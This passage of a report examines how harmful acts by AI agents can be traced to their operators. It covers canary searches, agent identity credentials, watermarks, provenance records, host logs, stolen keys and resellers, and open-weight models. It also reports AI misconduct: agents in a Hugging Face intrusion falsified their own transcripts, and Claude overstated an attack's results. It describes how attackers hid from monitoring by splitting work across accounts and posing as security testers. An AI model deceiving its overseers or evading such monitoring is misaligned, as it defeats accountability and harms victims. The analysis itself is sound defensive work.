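The most direct remedy is to search fewer sessions. If only 2,000 were active in the window, the two settings would return about 30 and four innocent matches, few enough for staff to read. Investigators can shorten the window if they know to the second when the agent read the canary. The ranking also helps, because staff can start with sessions that have every signal and leave those that barely qualify for later. They can then check the logs for details the search didn't cover, such as the bank's name or the rest of the exchange with the customer.

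Repeating the search could help even more. Suppose the fraud staff write to the scam agent on three occasions, using a fresh set of signals each time. If false matches were independent, a customer with one open session on each occasion would match all three times with a probability of 0.015 cubed, or about one in 300,000, while the guilty account would do so about 90% of the time. But false matches probably aren't independent, because a customer whose ordinary business resembles the signals will tend to match repeatedly. Large customers are also more likely to match falsely. An account with 100 sessions open at once has a 78% chance of at least one false match in a single search, so a busy reseller would match in most searches.

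A match on semantic signals therefore justifies keeping the relevant logs and having someone read them, but not suspending an account automatically, and certainly not naming a suspect. Suspension could shut down a clinic's booking agent or a shop's customer service because of a coincidence, whereas keeping the logs does little harm if the match is wrong. Chocron and colleagues likewise say that the threshold should depend on the consequences of a false match, and that the host should review a match before acting on it. An exact match on a random code in a file that nobody else would open is much stronger evidence, and might justify suspending the account while staff investigate. Even then, the match identifies only an account, which may be stolen or belong to a reseller.

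Canary searches can also be abused. A government could plant canaries on a banned newspaper's website to find out who was sending agents to read it. Chocron and colleagues want only authorised parties to make requests, and each request to be logged and auditable, but how well those safeguards work depends on who authorises the parties.

### Other ways to connect an act to its source

A canary connects an interaction to a host's account after trouble has started. Other methods require preparation beforehand, and each supplies a different link.

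| Method | Link it supplies | Who must cooperate | Main privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary search | From an interaction to a host's account | The host and an authorised investigator | The host searches innocent customers' sessions |
| Identifiers and delegation | From an agent to a user or organisation | The operator, the issuer of the credential and the services the agent visits | Services can follow the agent's activity, and the issuer or the state may learn whose it is |
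| Text watermark | From a text to a model, or in some designs to a user | The host | The host can recognise a customer's text wherever it appears |
| Behavioural watermark | From a log of actions to the agent's owner | The owner and whoever holds the log | The owner's key can reveal the agent's activity in other companies' logs |
| Provenance records | From a harm to the parties that contributed to it | Every party in the chain | Detailed records of prompts, decisions and users |

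### Agents that identify themselves

Under authenticated delegation, an agent carries a credential that a website can check. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) say the website should be able to verify that the visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular user, and that the user has permitted what it is trying to do. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards people already use to let one app read their calendar in another, so websites wouldn't need an entirely new login system.

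Many agents now use their owner's login, so the website can't tell the two apart. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends an access token that names both the user and the agent. If a customer disputes a purchase, the shop's log would then show whether the customer or the agent made it. Payment companies have begun to build such systems. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists a Google protocol in which the user signs a mandate tied to a particular transaction, and a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants.

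*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six of the 30 explicitly presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Seven published stable identifying strings and network addresses, which a website could use to recognise them. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests, so that a site could check that they came from it. The signature identifies only the product, so the website would still have to ask OpenAI which customer was using it.

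Identifiers work where a service, such as a shop or a bank, can turn away an agent that has none. An intruder with a stolen password doesn't present an identifier, and neither would a scam agent posing as a person. Identifiers are therefore most useful for unintended acts and commercial disputes, where the operator had no reason to hide.

They also need to identify the individual agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish each running instance, because identical copies of one agent can do different things. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that the law must connect each AI's actions to "the humans most able to control them". Instance identifiers are of limited use to a victim if none can be traced to a person.

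### China's sealed identities

China has gone further than most countries in building an identity system for agents. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reported on a national framework in June 2026. By late July, officials had issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in key industries, according to *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026). But Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* notes that the country's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for standards on agent identifiers and doesn't yet specify how anyone will authenticate them.

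*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system that is meant to make agents traceable without telling every website who owns them. The owner proves their identity once to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. That service gives a second agency, the State Information Center, a reference number but no name. The State Information Center links the number to the owner's agents. A website that demands accountability can then check on each call that the agent has a verified owner, and it keeps a record of the check.

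To trace an agent, a legal authority must first compel the State Information Center to hand over the reference number, and then compel the ministry to match that number to a name. Neither agency can do this alone. An employee who stole one database would get either the names or the agents, but could not match them.

This protection depends on two agencies of the same state, though, and He and colleagues concede that no technical barrier stops the state from compelling both, even improperly. The system does not notify the person whose identity the authority uncovers, and no oversight body can currently combine the two agencies' logs to check a whole trace. Websites also accumulate records of which agent called them and when, although these records contain no names. The system is a poor choice for someone who fears the government, though it may be a good one for someone who mainly fears companies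 that collect data.

Victims can't look up an agent's owner in the registration system themselves and must persuade the authorities to start a trace. Registration is voluntary, so a malicious operator can skip it unless the target requires a credential. A fraudster can also pay or coerce someone else to register the agent, and the trace then leads to that person instead. He and colleagues expect a black market in such registrations, as has happened with other real-name systems. A smaller problem is that agents sharing one connector can share a key, so the records may identify a group of agents without showing which one acted.

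The authors include staff of the agencies and the company involved. They wrote before the public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and report no measurements from real use. Their account is good evidence of how the system should work and of the weaknesses its builders admit to, but it can't show how often a trace would succeed.

### Watermarks in text and behaviour

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Usually, the software secretly favours some words at each step, and a detector later checks whether the favoured words are unusually common. The pattern can survive light editing, but paraphrasing the text with another model can remove it.

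*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) defines a watermarking scheme with a function called Trace, which takes a text and returns the user who produced it. The scheme is designed to handle a limited number of users who pool their texts to confuse the tracing. Chocron and colleagues argue that a watermark shows at best which model wrote a text and never which account, but that is true only of a mark that every customer shares. A host that adopted the tracing scheme could perhaps identify a scammer's account from the messages a victim had saved, without planting anything. However, the host would have to mark every user's text in advance, and could then also identify an anonymous whistleblower who had used the model to polish a letter.

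An agent often leaves behind a record of its actions rather than text. An intrusion may consist of commands and deleted files. *AgentMark* (2026) gives a milder example in which an agent writes that it bookmarked a post, but the log records only a "bookmark" action, so the watermark in the agent's words is lost. AgentMark instead puts an identifier into the agent's sequence of actions. At each step, the agent estimates how likely it would be to take each possible action, and a hidden code influences which one it picks without changing those odds, so the task should go as well as before.

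Logs are often incomplete, which makes watermarks that depend on counting steps hard to detect. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark based on which actions tend to follow others, so a detector can start anywhere in the log. The paper reports reliable detection in damaged logs where watermarks tied to step numbers failed.

A behavioural watermark mainly protects an honest owner. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a seller of shopping agents who disputes a purchase in a marketplace's log. Someone with the owner's secret key can check whether the logged actions carry the owner's mark, if the log kept enough detail. But everyone with access to the logs can see the marked actions, and an attacker who collects enough of them may learn to imitate the pattern and make someone else's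 agent look guilty. The absence of a mark proves very little, because a criminal who builds an agent for an attack would have no reason to mark it.

### Provenance records and the responsibility tensor

Provenance records are logs of how an outcome came about, including what an agent received, which tools it used and who supplied them. They become important when investigators know who was involved but the parties blame each other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agent developers build in logs of inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Deployers should protect those logs from tampering. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep the records consistent across organisations.

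Such detailed logs may contain medical notes, trade secrets or private messages. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reduces this exposure by recording which agent and model acted, when, and with which tool, while keeping only a hash of what the agent sent to the tool. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor can use it to confirm that a document is the original without reading everyone else's. But the auditor still needs the document, which can't be recovered from the hash if the operator has deleted it.

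*Auditable Agents* (2026) found that checking each action beforehand and producing a tamper-evident record added less than ten milliseconds, so speed is a minor obstacle. Who can write to the record matters more. Agents in the Hugging Face case falsified parts of their own transcripts, so the agent must not have access to the software that keeps the log.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want to use such records to calculate how much responsibility each party bears. They start with a party's causal contribution, which is the probability of the harm in the run as it happened minus the probability in the same run without that party's relevant decisions. They then ask whether a reasonably informed party in that role should have foreseen the harm. If so, the party's share is proportional to its contribution; otherwise it is zero. Any remaining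 responsibility falls to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards, monitoring or compensation.

In a hypothetical case, an agent deletes a live database. The tool maker supplied a delete command that doesn't ask for confirmation, and the operator gave the agent access to everything. Suppose the chance of the deletion was 0.9, but would have been 0.3 if the command had asked for confirmation and 0.6 if the operator had restricted access. The tool maker's contribution is then 0.6 and the operator's is 0.3. If both should have foreseen the harm, the tool maker bears twice the operator's share. If institutions bear 10%, the tool maker bears 60% and the operator 30%. But the formula gives no basis for assigning institutions 10% rather than 40%, so it determines the ratio between the two companies' shares but not how much either owes.

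The "responsibility tensor" is a table with three axes: the party, the harm, and the dimension of responsibility. Hu and colleagues discuss eight dimensions, including law, morality, professional conduct and technical standards. Each cell contains a number between 0 and 1, and a weighted average across the dimensions gives the party's overall share. People have to choose the weights for each setting, and much of what goes into the cells also depends on human judgement about foreseeability and duty.

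Their worked example concerns a web-browsing agent that made a badly aimed search and later went to an outside search engine. They blame the search skill's developer for the bad search, because it set no limits on what the agent retrieved, and the platform operator for the later step, because it didn't restrict where the agent could go. They assign these failures to cells in the table but don't calculate any shares. The experiment behind the example showed that monitors could spot many failing runs from their early steps, much more reliably than chance. This is useful for stopping an agent in time, but a step that predicts failure may not have caused it, and a failed task may not have harmed anyone.

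The formula also mishandles harms with more than one sufficient cause, an old problem about causation. Suppose the tool maker and the operator each made a mistake that would have destroyed the database on its own. Had either one acted properly, the other's mistake would still have destroyed it, so the formula gives each a causal contribution of zero. Hu and colleagues add a rule that no foreseeable contributor may escape responsibility, but it applies only to parties whose contribution is above zero. Both companies would therefore escape responsibility, and the whole burden would fall on institutions.

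Expense is a more practical objection. Before deployment, Hu and colleagues want every party to document its obligations and how far it can intervene, and they want every combination of components that might be active together to be tested. An agent with 20 tools has more than a million possible combinations. Critics say such demands favour large firms. Hu and colleagues reply that lack of trust is the real obstacle to the use of agents. That may be true, but the tests would still be expensive, and a small firm could reasonably want to test only the combinations most likely to do damage.

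People will also disagree about the weights. Hu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the value judgements are written down where others can challenge them. Companies that work together could agree on weights in a contract before anything goes wrong. But the owner of the destroyed database would not have signed that contract, and would have little reason to accept a formula the companies chose for themselves.

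## What can hosts and compute providers see when attackers rent or steal access?

A host can usually read what a customer asked and what the model answered, but its records may list the wrong customer. A compute provider usually knows who rents a machine and how hard it is working, but seldom knows what the machine is doing. Attackers exploit both gaps when they steal someone's access, buy it from a reseller or spread one job across many accounts.

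### What each company records

A host can log the text and time of each request, the network address it came from, and the API key used, which is a long password that a program sends with its requests. Billing records add a name, an email address and a payment card, any of which may be false or stolen.

A host's staff can learn a lot from patterns of use before they read any text. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers whose accounts sent several requests per second at their peak, too fast for a person to type. Anthropic also concluded that the model was sifting through stolen data, because the amounts of text going in and coming out were so different.

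The text of a request doesn't reliably show the customer's purpose. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face tried to analyse its logs with commercial models, but the hosts' safety filters couldn't distinguish the victim from an attacker and blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's staff instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines.

A host also can't rely on the model's account of what happened. In the espionage case, Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The host's log may therefore show a successful break-in that never happened, and the host needs the supposed victim to check.

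Hosts sometimes have no text to read, because some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the host doesn't keep their prompts and outputs. A hospital or law firm has good reasons to want this. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on eight months of investigations, lists abuse of such agreements among the ways researchers linked to adversarial states evaded the company's access controls.

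Besides rental and connection records, a compute provider usually knows how long each machine ran and how heavily it used its processors. Encryption hides the content of most network traffic. The provider may be able to look inside a customer's machine, but contracts and privacy law discourage it from doing so without a specific reason. If it looks only at machine use, it will probably miss an agent that calls a hosted model, because the model runs elsewhere and the rented server has little to do. Training a large model is much easier to notice because it occupies many chips for weeks.

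### Stolen keys and resellers

A thief who steals an API key gets free use of the model, something to sell, and what Anthropic calls "cover", because the host logs the activity under the key's legitimate owner. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic would blend in with the owners'. In another case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the name on the account would have led investigators to the first victim.

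The log can still help if it shows the key in use from an unfamiliar address, at unusual hours, or for work unlike the owner's. Such signs can clear the owner fairly quickly, but they don't identify the attacker, who may have bought the key from a broker and had no contact with the thief.

Resellers add another layer between the host and the user, though a legitimate reseller has its own customer records. The fraudulent resellers that Anthropic describes open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then use these accounts and stolen keys to sell access to people the host would refuse. They may replace a key as soon as it stops working, which scatters one buyer's requests among many unrelated accounts.

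Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, sent its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. In one instance, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests over ten days. Spread evenly, that is fewer than six requests per account per day, which would look like light use by an ordinary person, so a single account might reveal little. The public has only Anthropic's version of events, and Anthropic competes with Moonshot.

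The text sent through an account can sometimes identify people better than the account details do. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's customers believed they were talking to Kimi while their internal code and live passwords were going to a company they had never dealt with. In a separate espionage case, Anthropic placed a group of Chinese-speaking operators in Changsha, in Hunan province, and identified two of them as undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive cyber operations. These details probably came from what the operators typed, since customer records seem an unlikely source, but Anthropic does not say so.

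### How Anthropic traced an espionage campaign

Splitting a job across accounts makes even accurate customer records hard to interpret. Suppose an attacker uses one account to ask a model to list the computers on a network, another to check whether some passwords work, and a third to sort a database by subject. Each request could come from a security consultant or an office administrator. The host sees an attack only if it connects the accounts, perhaps through a shared network address, a shared payment card, similar wording or mentions of the same target.

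A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 worked in roughly this way. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team studying dangerous capabilities, described the group's methods at a congressional hearing in December 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The group used many accounts to run separate copies of Claude, each doing part of the work on different targets, and passed the work off as legitimate security testing. Anthropic's safeguards failed to stop the campaign at the start.

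One of Anthropic's detection systems flagged the activity in mid-September 2025, within two weeks of the first attack the company could confirm. Over the next ten days, staff investigated the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as they found them and notified affected organisations. They counted about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

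Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting to a break-in or deciding which stolen data to keep. In one example from Anthropic, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

Those short interventions may have helped investigators, because the agents had to wait for someone to approve the next step. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the group mostly worked from nine to six and didn't work weekends. Working hours may therefore remain a useful clue as long as attackers want a person to approve their agents' decisions.

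### The evidence against China

Anthropic has "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. It gave no evidence for this in its November report, but Klein and Graham later described some. The group concealed its access to Claude through a network that overlapped with infrastructure earlier Chinese state-sponsored attackers had used. The targets matched what Klein thought China's Ministry of State Security would want. The operators followed the Chinese working day, including the lunch break, and stopped for holidays. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

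These clues differ considerably in strength. Working hours are easy to fake, and several countries share China's time zone. A holiday narrows the list of possible countries, but Klein mentioned only one, on which the group "appeared" to be inactive, whereas Graham's written testimony refers to holidays in the plural. The targets, large technology companies and foreign ministries, would interest many governments. The overlap in infrastructure is potentially much better evidence, especially if only one group could use the network, but Anthropic has not published the details that outsiders would need to judge this.

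China rejected the accusation. According to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said on 14 November that he was not familiar with the report, criticised "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking. A government would say this whether or not it was involved, so his statement hardly changes the probability that China was. But he was right about the lack of evidence, because the report contained none showing who the attackers were.

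Security researchers complained about the same omission. They wanted indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses or malicious files that let other organisations recognise the same intruder. One consultant's verdict, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, was "90% Flex 10% Value". The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that an organisation can infer the same campaign hit it if it finds the same tools or addresses in its own logs, but that without indicators it has nothing to compare those logs with.

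Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements. This protects those organisations and may let some of them check parts of the attribution, but it doesn't help victims who didn't receive the indicators. Anthropic did publish network addresses and domain names for several other groups in its September 2026 report, which suggests that at least some of this information can be public without ruining an investigation.

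Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, doubted that espionage was the whole purpose. She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have used a private model, and that choosing a closely monitored American one suggested it wanted to be seen. But the group worked hard to hide its connections and deceive the model, which would be odd if it wanted attention. Graham favours the simpler explanation that the attackers chose Claude because it was better at writing code and acting as an agent, and accepted the risk of getting caught.

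The public evidence gives outsiders reason to consider China the leading suspect, but not enough to reach high confidence independently. Anthropic also has an interest in how people read the case, because Graham cited it in the same testimony to argue for restricting China's access to advanced chips. A public statement from a company or agency that had examined the indicators would help more than further detail about when the operators took lunch breaks. Whether China would be legally responsible for such a group is a separate question.

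### How Microsoft pursued the resellers of stolen access

When attackers used leaked logins to enter Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, the names in Microsoft's records were those of the customers whose logins had leaked, so Microsoft had to find out who was using the accounts. Microsoft was the host and OpenAI the developer. The attackers belonged to a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139, which collected the logins from public sources and also entered other hosted AI services. Claims Journal (2025) reported that members altered the services and sold access to others, along with instructions for producing harmful material such as nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

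In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, according to Security Affairs. American courts allow suits against unnamed defendants, and a company can use them to obtain orders and evidence that help identify the defendants. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. When the filings became public, members of the network discussed them online and speculated about one another's identities, and some blamed each other in messages to Microsoft's lawyers.

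In February 2025, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* announced an amended complaint naming the people the company considered the main developers of the tools. Neowin's *Microsoft cracks down on global cybercrime network, Storm-2139, exploiting generative AI* lists four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, who used the aliases "Fiz", "Drago", "cg-dot" and "Asakuri". Microsoft said it had also identified two members, in Florida and Illinois, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

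There is no public explanation of how Microsoft connected each alias to a name. The host's logs alone are unlikely to have been enough, since the logins were stolen. The seized website and the members' conversations were more promising, because people who sell access have to advertise, take payments and answer customers' questions, which can leave evidence of who they are. A thief who quietly uses a stolen key without selling access leaves far less of this evidence.

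The order's most certain effect was the seizure of a website. It also unsettled the group and probably made some buyers wonder how private their purchases were. But a Virginia court has little practical power over a defendant in Iran, and naming people in a civil complaint doesn't prove the allegations against them. The seizure also didn't secure the stolen logins; only the customers and Microsoft could do that, by cancelling them.

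### What Modal could know about the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 worked partly from machines belonging to Modal, a compute provider that runs customers' code. They had no Modal account, but used an application that one of Modal's customers had built to compile and run code. The customer had put it on a public address without a login, so anyone on the internet could use it. Hugging Face's technical timeline described the application as the agents' launchpad.

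Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, described only the misuse of a customer's exposed application, although an early Axios report, *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), called Modal the second company that the agents had hacked. Modal said in *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* that neither its platform nor the isolation between customers had failed, and that the agents' code ran only inside that customer's container. The company added that such applications are never exposed without a login by default, and that customers can restrict who connects and where their code may send traffic.

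That is the provider's account of its own security, but Hugging Face's description is consistent with it. In both accounts, the facility was open to the public, and nothing published so far suggests that the agents broke through Modal's isolation.

Modal would have known which customer owned the application and could presumably see when it ran, how much computing it used and which addresses it contacted. It has not said which of these records it kept, or whether anything looked unusual at the time. A burst of activity on a service designed to run strangers' code might look like ordinary heavy use. The customer was closer to the agents because its application received their code, but the application required no login, so the customer had no accounts to match the code to.

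A victim who traced the attack to Modal and persuaded Modal to name its customer would have found someone who had left an application unsecured. If the customer had logged the network address from which the agents reached the application, the victim could have traced that next. It might have led towards OpenAI, or only to another machine that the agents were using on the way. Liability law would determine whether the customer was careless enough to owe the victim anything, but carelessness wouldn't make the customer the attacker.

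### Proposals to make providers identify their customers

Know-your-customer rules require a company to verify a customer's identity before or while selling them a service. Banks have long had to do this. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed similar rules for cloud companies, to make it harder for foreign attackers to rent American machines.

The draft would have applied to companies that rent out computing power, storage and similar resources, known as "infrastructure as a service" providers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* summarises the main duties. A US provider would have to verify the identity of its foreign customers and ensure that its foreign resellers did the same. The commerce secretary could prohibit or restrict business with particular foreign customers, or with whole countries.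 Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity.

Making the provider responsible for its resellers is probably the most useful part for attribution, because otherwise an attacker can buy from a reseller in a country with no such rule. But the draft was written for companies that rent out machines, and one that only sells a model's answers over a network would probably fall outside it. The rule might have helped to trace the server that an attacker's agent ran on, but not the model account that directed the agent.

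Commerce took comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024, and companies would have had a year to set up their checks once the rule became final, according to Mondaq. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the draft was based on two presidential orders, one from 2021 on cyber threats and a later one from President Biden on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. The identity checks came from the order on cyber threats, so Commerce could perhaps still finish that part, but companies currently have no duty to follow the proposal.

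US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company may be able to rent the same chips in a data centre outside China. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require a licence for such rentals. The House of Representatives passed one version in 2024 and another in January 2026, but neither appears to have become law. The bill is mainly about who may use powerful chips, and it would help investigators only indirectly, because providers would have to find out who their customers are to comply.

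### Would identity checks work?

Identity checks would help most with attackers who rent a server in their own name, or in a name that can be traced to them. A verified identity document is a much better lead than a disposable email address, and the host has it before anything goes wrong. Checks also make it more expensive to open accounts in bulk, which could matter a good deal to resellers, whose business depends on replacing accounts faster than hosts can ban them.

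Identity checks would have done less in the cases described here. Storm-2139 used the logins of real customers, who would have passed any check. At Modal, a check would have confirmed the identity of the customer who left the application open. The group behind GTG-1002 managed a large set of accounts and its own concealed network, and an intelligence service could probably find people willing to open accounts under their real names. Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking criminal who targeted the checks themselves. He automated parts of the identity checks at online exchanges and marketplaces, and he tricked real people into completing genuine checks, then took over their verified sessions. The service would have a record of a real person with valid documents, and that person would not know what had happened.

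Attackers can replace banned accounts too. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Anthropic says that a single alleged campaign by Alibaba to copy its models' abilities had almost 5,000 fraudulent accounts in one pool, and that when it closed them, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. Copying a model's abilities is a different offence from hacking and needs far more traffic, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. They do suggest that a determined customer with money will pay to replace banned accounts.

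Simpler measures than identity checks may be more effective against stolen keys. A host can let customers limit a key to certain network addresses or cap its spending, and can warn them when a key's use changes suddenly. These measures don't require customers to prove who they are, and they stop misuse earlier, since an identity record is useful mainly after the harm.

Identity checks would mostly reduce the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. To find out which customers are foreign, a provider has to ask everyone, and according to Mondaq, companies would have to keep personal information on current and prospective customers. Thieves and some governments would want that information, and a journalist or dissident who rents a small server may be safer if the provider never learned their name. A rule could reduce the harm by exempting small purchases, setting short deletion dates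 and requiring a legal order before anyone opens the file. But that exemption would also cover many agents, which don't need a large machine.

Keeping prompts and outputs intrudes on customers more than keeping their names, because people tell models about their illnesses, employers and quarrels. Anthropic argues, in its discussion of biological research, that safe access to its most capable models will require both evidence that a customer is legitimate and enough retained data to detect misuse. The GTG-1002 case supports this, since investigators could not have spent ten days tracing the attack without logs. But hosts could keep the full text only for sessions that their detection systems flag, and delete the rest after a short time. They would then lose some evidence when a victim reported an attack months later, as could easily have happened at RubyGems.

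Strict rules in one country could send attackers to providers elsewhere, along with honest customers who dislike the paperwork. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic could detect GTG-1002 and share information with the US government only because the group had to use an American company's systems. If that is right, a host that turns attackers away also stops seeing what they do.

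It is hard to say how many attackers would leave. The operators of GTG-1002 chose a monitored service when they presumably had others available, so a better model can outweigh the risk of detection. That advantage shrinks as rival models catch up. Anthropic's 2026 cases already include attackers who used several companies' models at once. If the strictest host had refused one of them, that attacker could have sent more of the work to the others.

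## What stays traceable when models run on open weights or scattered machines?

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without an account or a host, so an attacker can avoid leaving records with a host. Investigators then have no log of what the model received and returned unless they find the attacker's own machine. When a model runs across many people's machines, records may still exist, but nobody has all of them.

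### Open weights on the operator's own machines

If an operator runs an open-weight agent on a home computer, no outside company has the agent's prompts and outputs or a customer account for the operator, so there are no company logs to search for canaries. The site that distributed the weights may have a record of the download, but a popular model is downloaded many times, and the operator may have copied the file from someone else. The developer doesn't know who is running the model.

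Evidence may remain in the victim's server logs, in an internet provider's records and on the operator's computer. But the operator can delete the agent's transcripts or never save them, so police need to reach the computer sooner than they would if a host also had a copy of the transcripts.

A model's size affects how much of a trail its operator leaves. At one byte per parameter, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs about 405 gigabytes of memory, or at least six data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own that much hardware, so many operators would have to rent it and leave records with a compute provider. The provider would also see that the chips were in heavy use. A model with 8 billion parameters fits on a single gaming card, so its operator doesn't need to rent anything.

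Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The developer can take down its own copy, but the others will keep working. Police can seize a machine, a compute provider can end a rental and an internet provider can cut a connection, but each has to know which machine to act on. OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they were running on its own systems. No company could have stopped a stranger's open-weight agent in the same way.

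### Linking a modified copy to its parent

Investigators who find an unknown model, or can at least send it questions, may be able to work out which published model it came from by fingerprinting it. Fingerprinting relies on traits that a model acquired in training and that its copies tend to inherit. Unlike a watermark, which a developer has to insert before release, a fingerprint needs no preparation. The file's name is weak evidence of its origin, and copies can be disguised in other ways too. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) lists several, such as training the copy further, removing some of its parameters, storing them less precisely or changing their order, all of which can leave the model's main abilities intact.

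*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a suspect model derives from another by looking for shared mistakes, much as scholars use shared errors to work out which manuscript a scribe copied. The method gives the original model multiple-choice questions, each several times with the options in a different order. It keeps the questions that the model consistently and confidently gets wrong, favouring mistakes that unrelated models seldom make. It then gives those questions to the suspect model and counts how often that model chooses the same wrong answer.

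In one example, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained to follow instructions agreed with the original on 39 of 40 selected questions, while Qwen3-1.7B, which was treated as unrelated, agreed on 10. With 40 questions picked at random, the figures were 32 and 21, so the choice of questions made a large difference to how clearly the test separated the two models.

Across 770 pairs of models, the test detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a setting where it wrongly linked 1% of the unrelated ones. It detected 93.5% when the variation included deployment choices, such as the instructions people gave the model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports near-zero false positives for a different test on about 700 suspect models, though with only five original models.

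As with canaries, false matches add up in a search. If investigators compare a suspect model with 200 published models, only one of which is its parent, they should expect about two false matches and a roughly 12% chance of missing the real parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) objects that existing tests rely on rules of thumb without rigorous statistical guarantees. Zhang and colleagues also assume that nobody has altered the model or its interface to defeat the test, but a criminal who knew about fingerprinting might do so.

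The larger difficulty is getting the suspect model to answer questions. Investigators can't put multiple-choice questions to an agent that is breaking into a server. A scam agent does reply to messages, but its operator might notice if a bank customer sent dozens of such questions. Fingerprinting is therefore most useful once police have seized a machine, or when someone offers a suspicious model as a service.

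Even a conclusive match identifies the model's lineage, not its user, but it can help investigators decide where to look next. If the developer has never published the model's weights, a match suggests that the agent was calling a host, whose logs investigators can ask for, or that someone has stolen the weights.

### Inference on volunteers' machines

People whose computers are too small to run a large model can use other people's computers as well. In BigScience's *Petals*, a volunteer network, each user loads part of a model and other participants run the rest. One machine might run the first 20 layers and send the results to a second machine, which runs the next 20, and so on until the last layer produces the next word.

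When volunteers each run part of a model, no host has a complete log. A volunteer running the middle layers handles long lists of numbers and probably doesn't save them. The volunteer running the first layers could perhaps reconstruct the user's words from those numbers, but only if they were recording at the time. Connection data is more likely to survive, because the machines exchange traffic with one another and users need some way to find a machine for each part of the model. Investigators might learn that an IP address in Lyon was using the network at 2:10, but they would need the user's computer to find out what the user was doing.

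A volunteer who disconnects won't stop an attack if another machine can run the same layers of the model. Whoever helps users find those machines could refuse to serve a suspicious address, but the user could return from another one. It would usually make little sense to blame the volunteers, since they know even less about a stranger's purpose than the Modal customer who left an application open.

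Running a model across scattered machines is slow, which probably limits the danger for now. BigScience reports a top speed of 6 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for Llama 2 70B. At that speed, an agent that wrote 1,000 tokens before each action would take almost three minutes per action, whereas the accounts in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign sent several requests per second. An attacker who needed speed would do better to rent a few chips.

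*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a network in which no participant obtains the complete weights, either in training or in use. If this works as intended, nobody can run the model outside the network. The network's operators could then require accounts and cut off an attacker, which is impossible with open weights, but they could also choose to keep no records.

### How distributed training works

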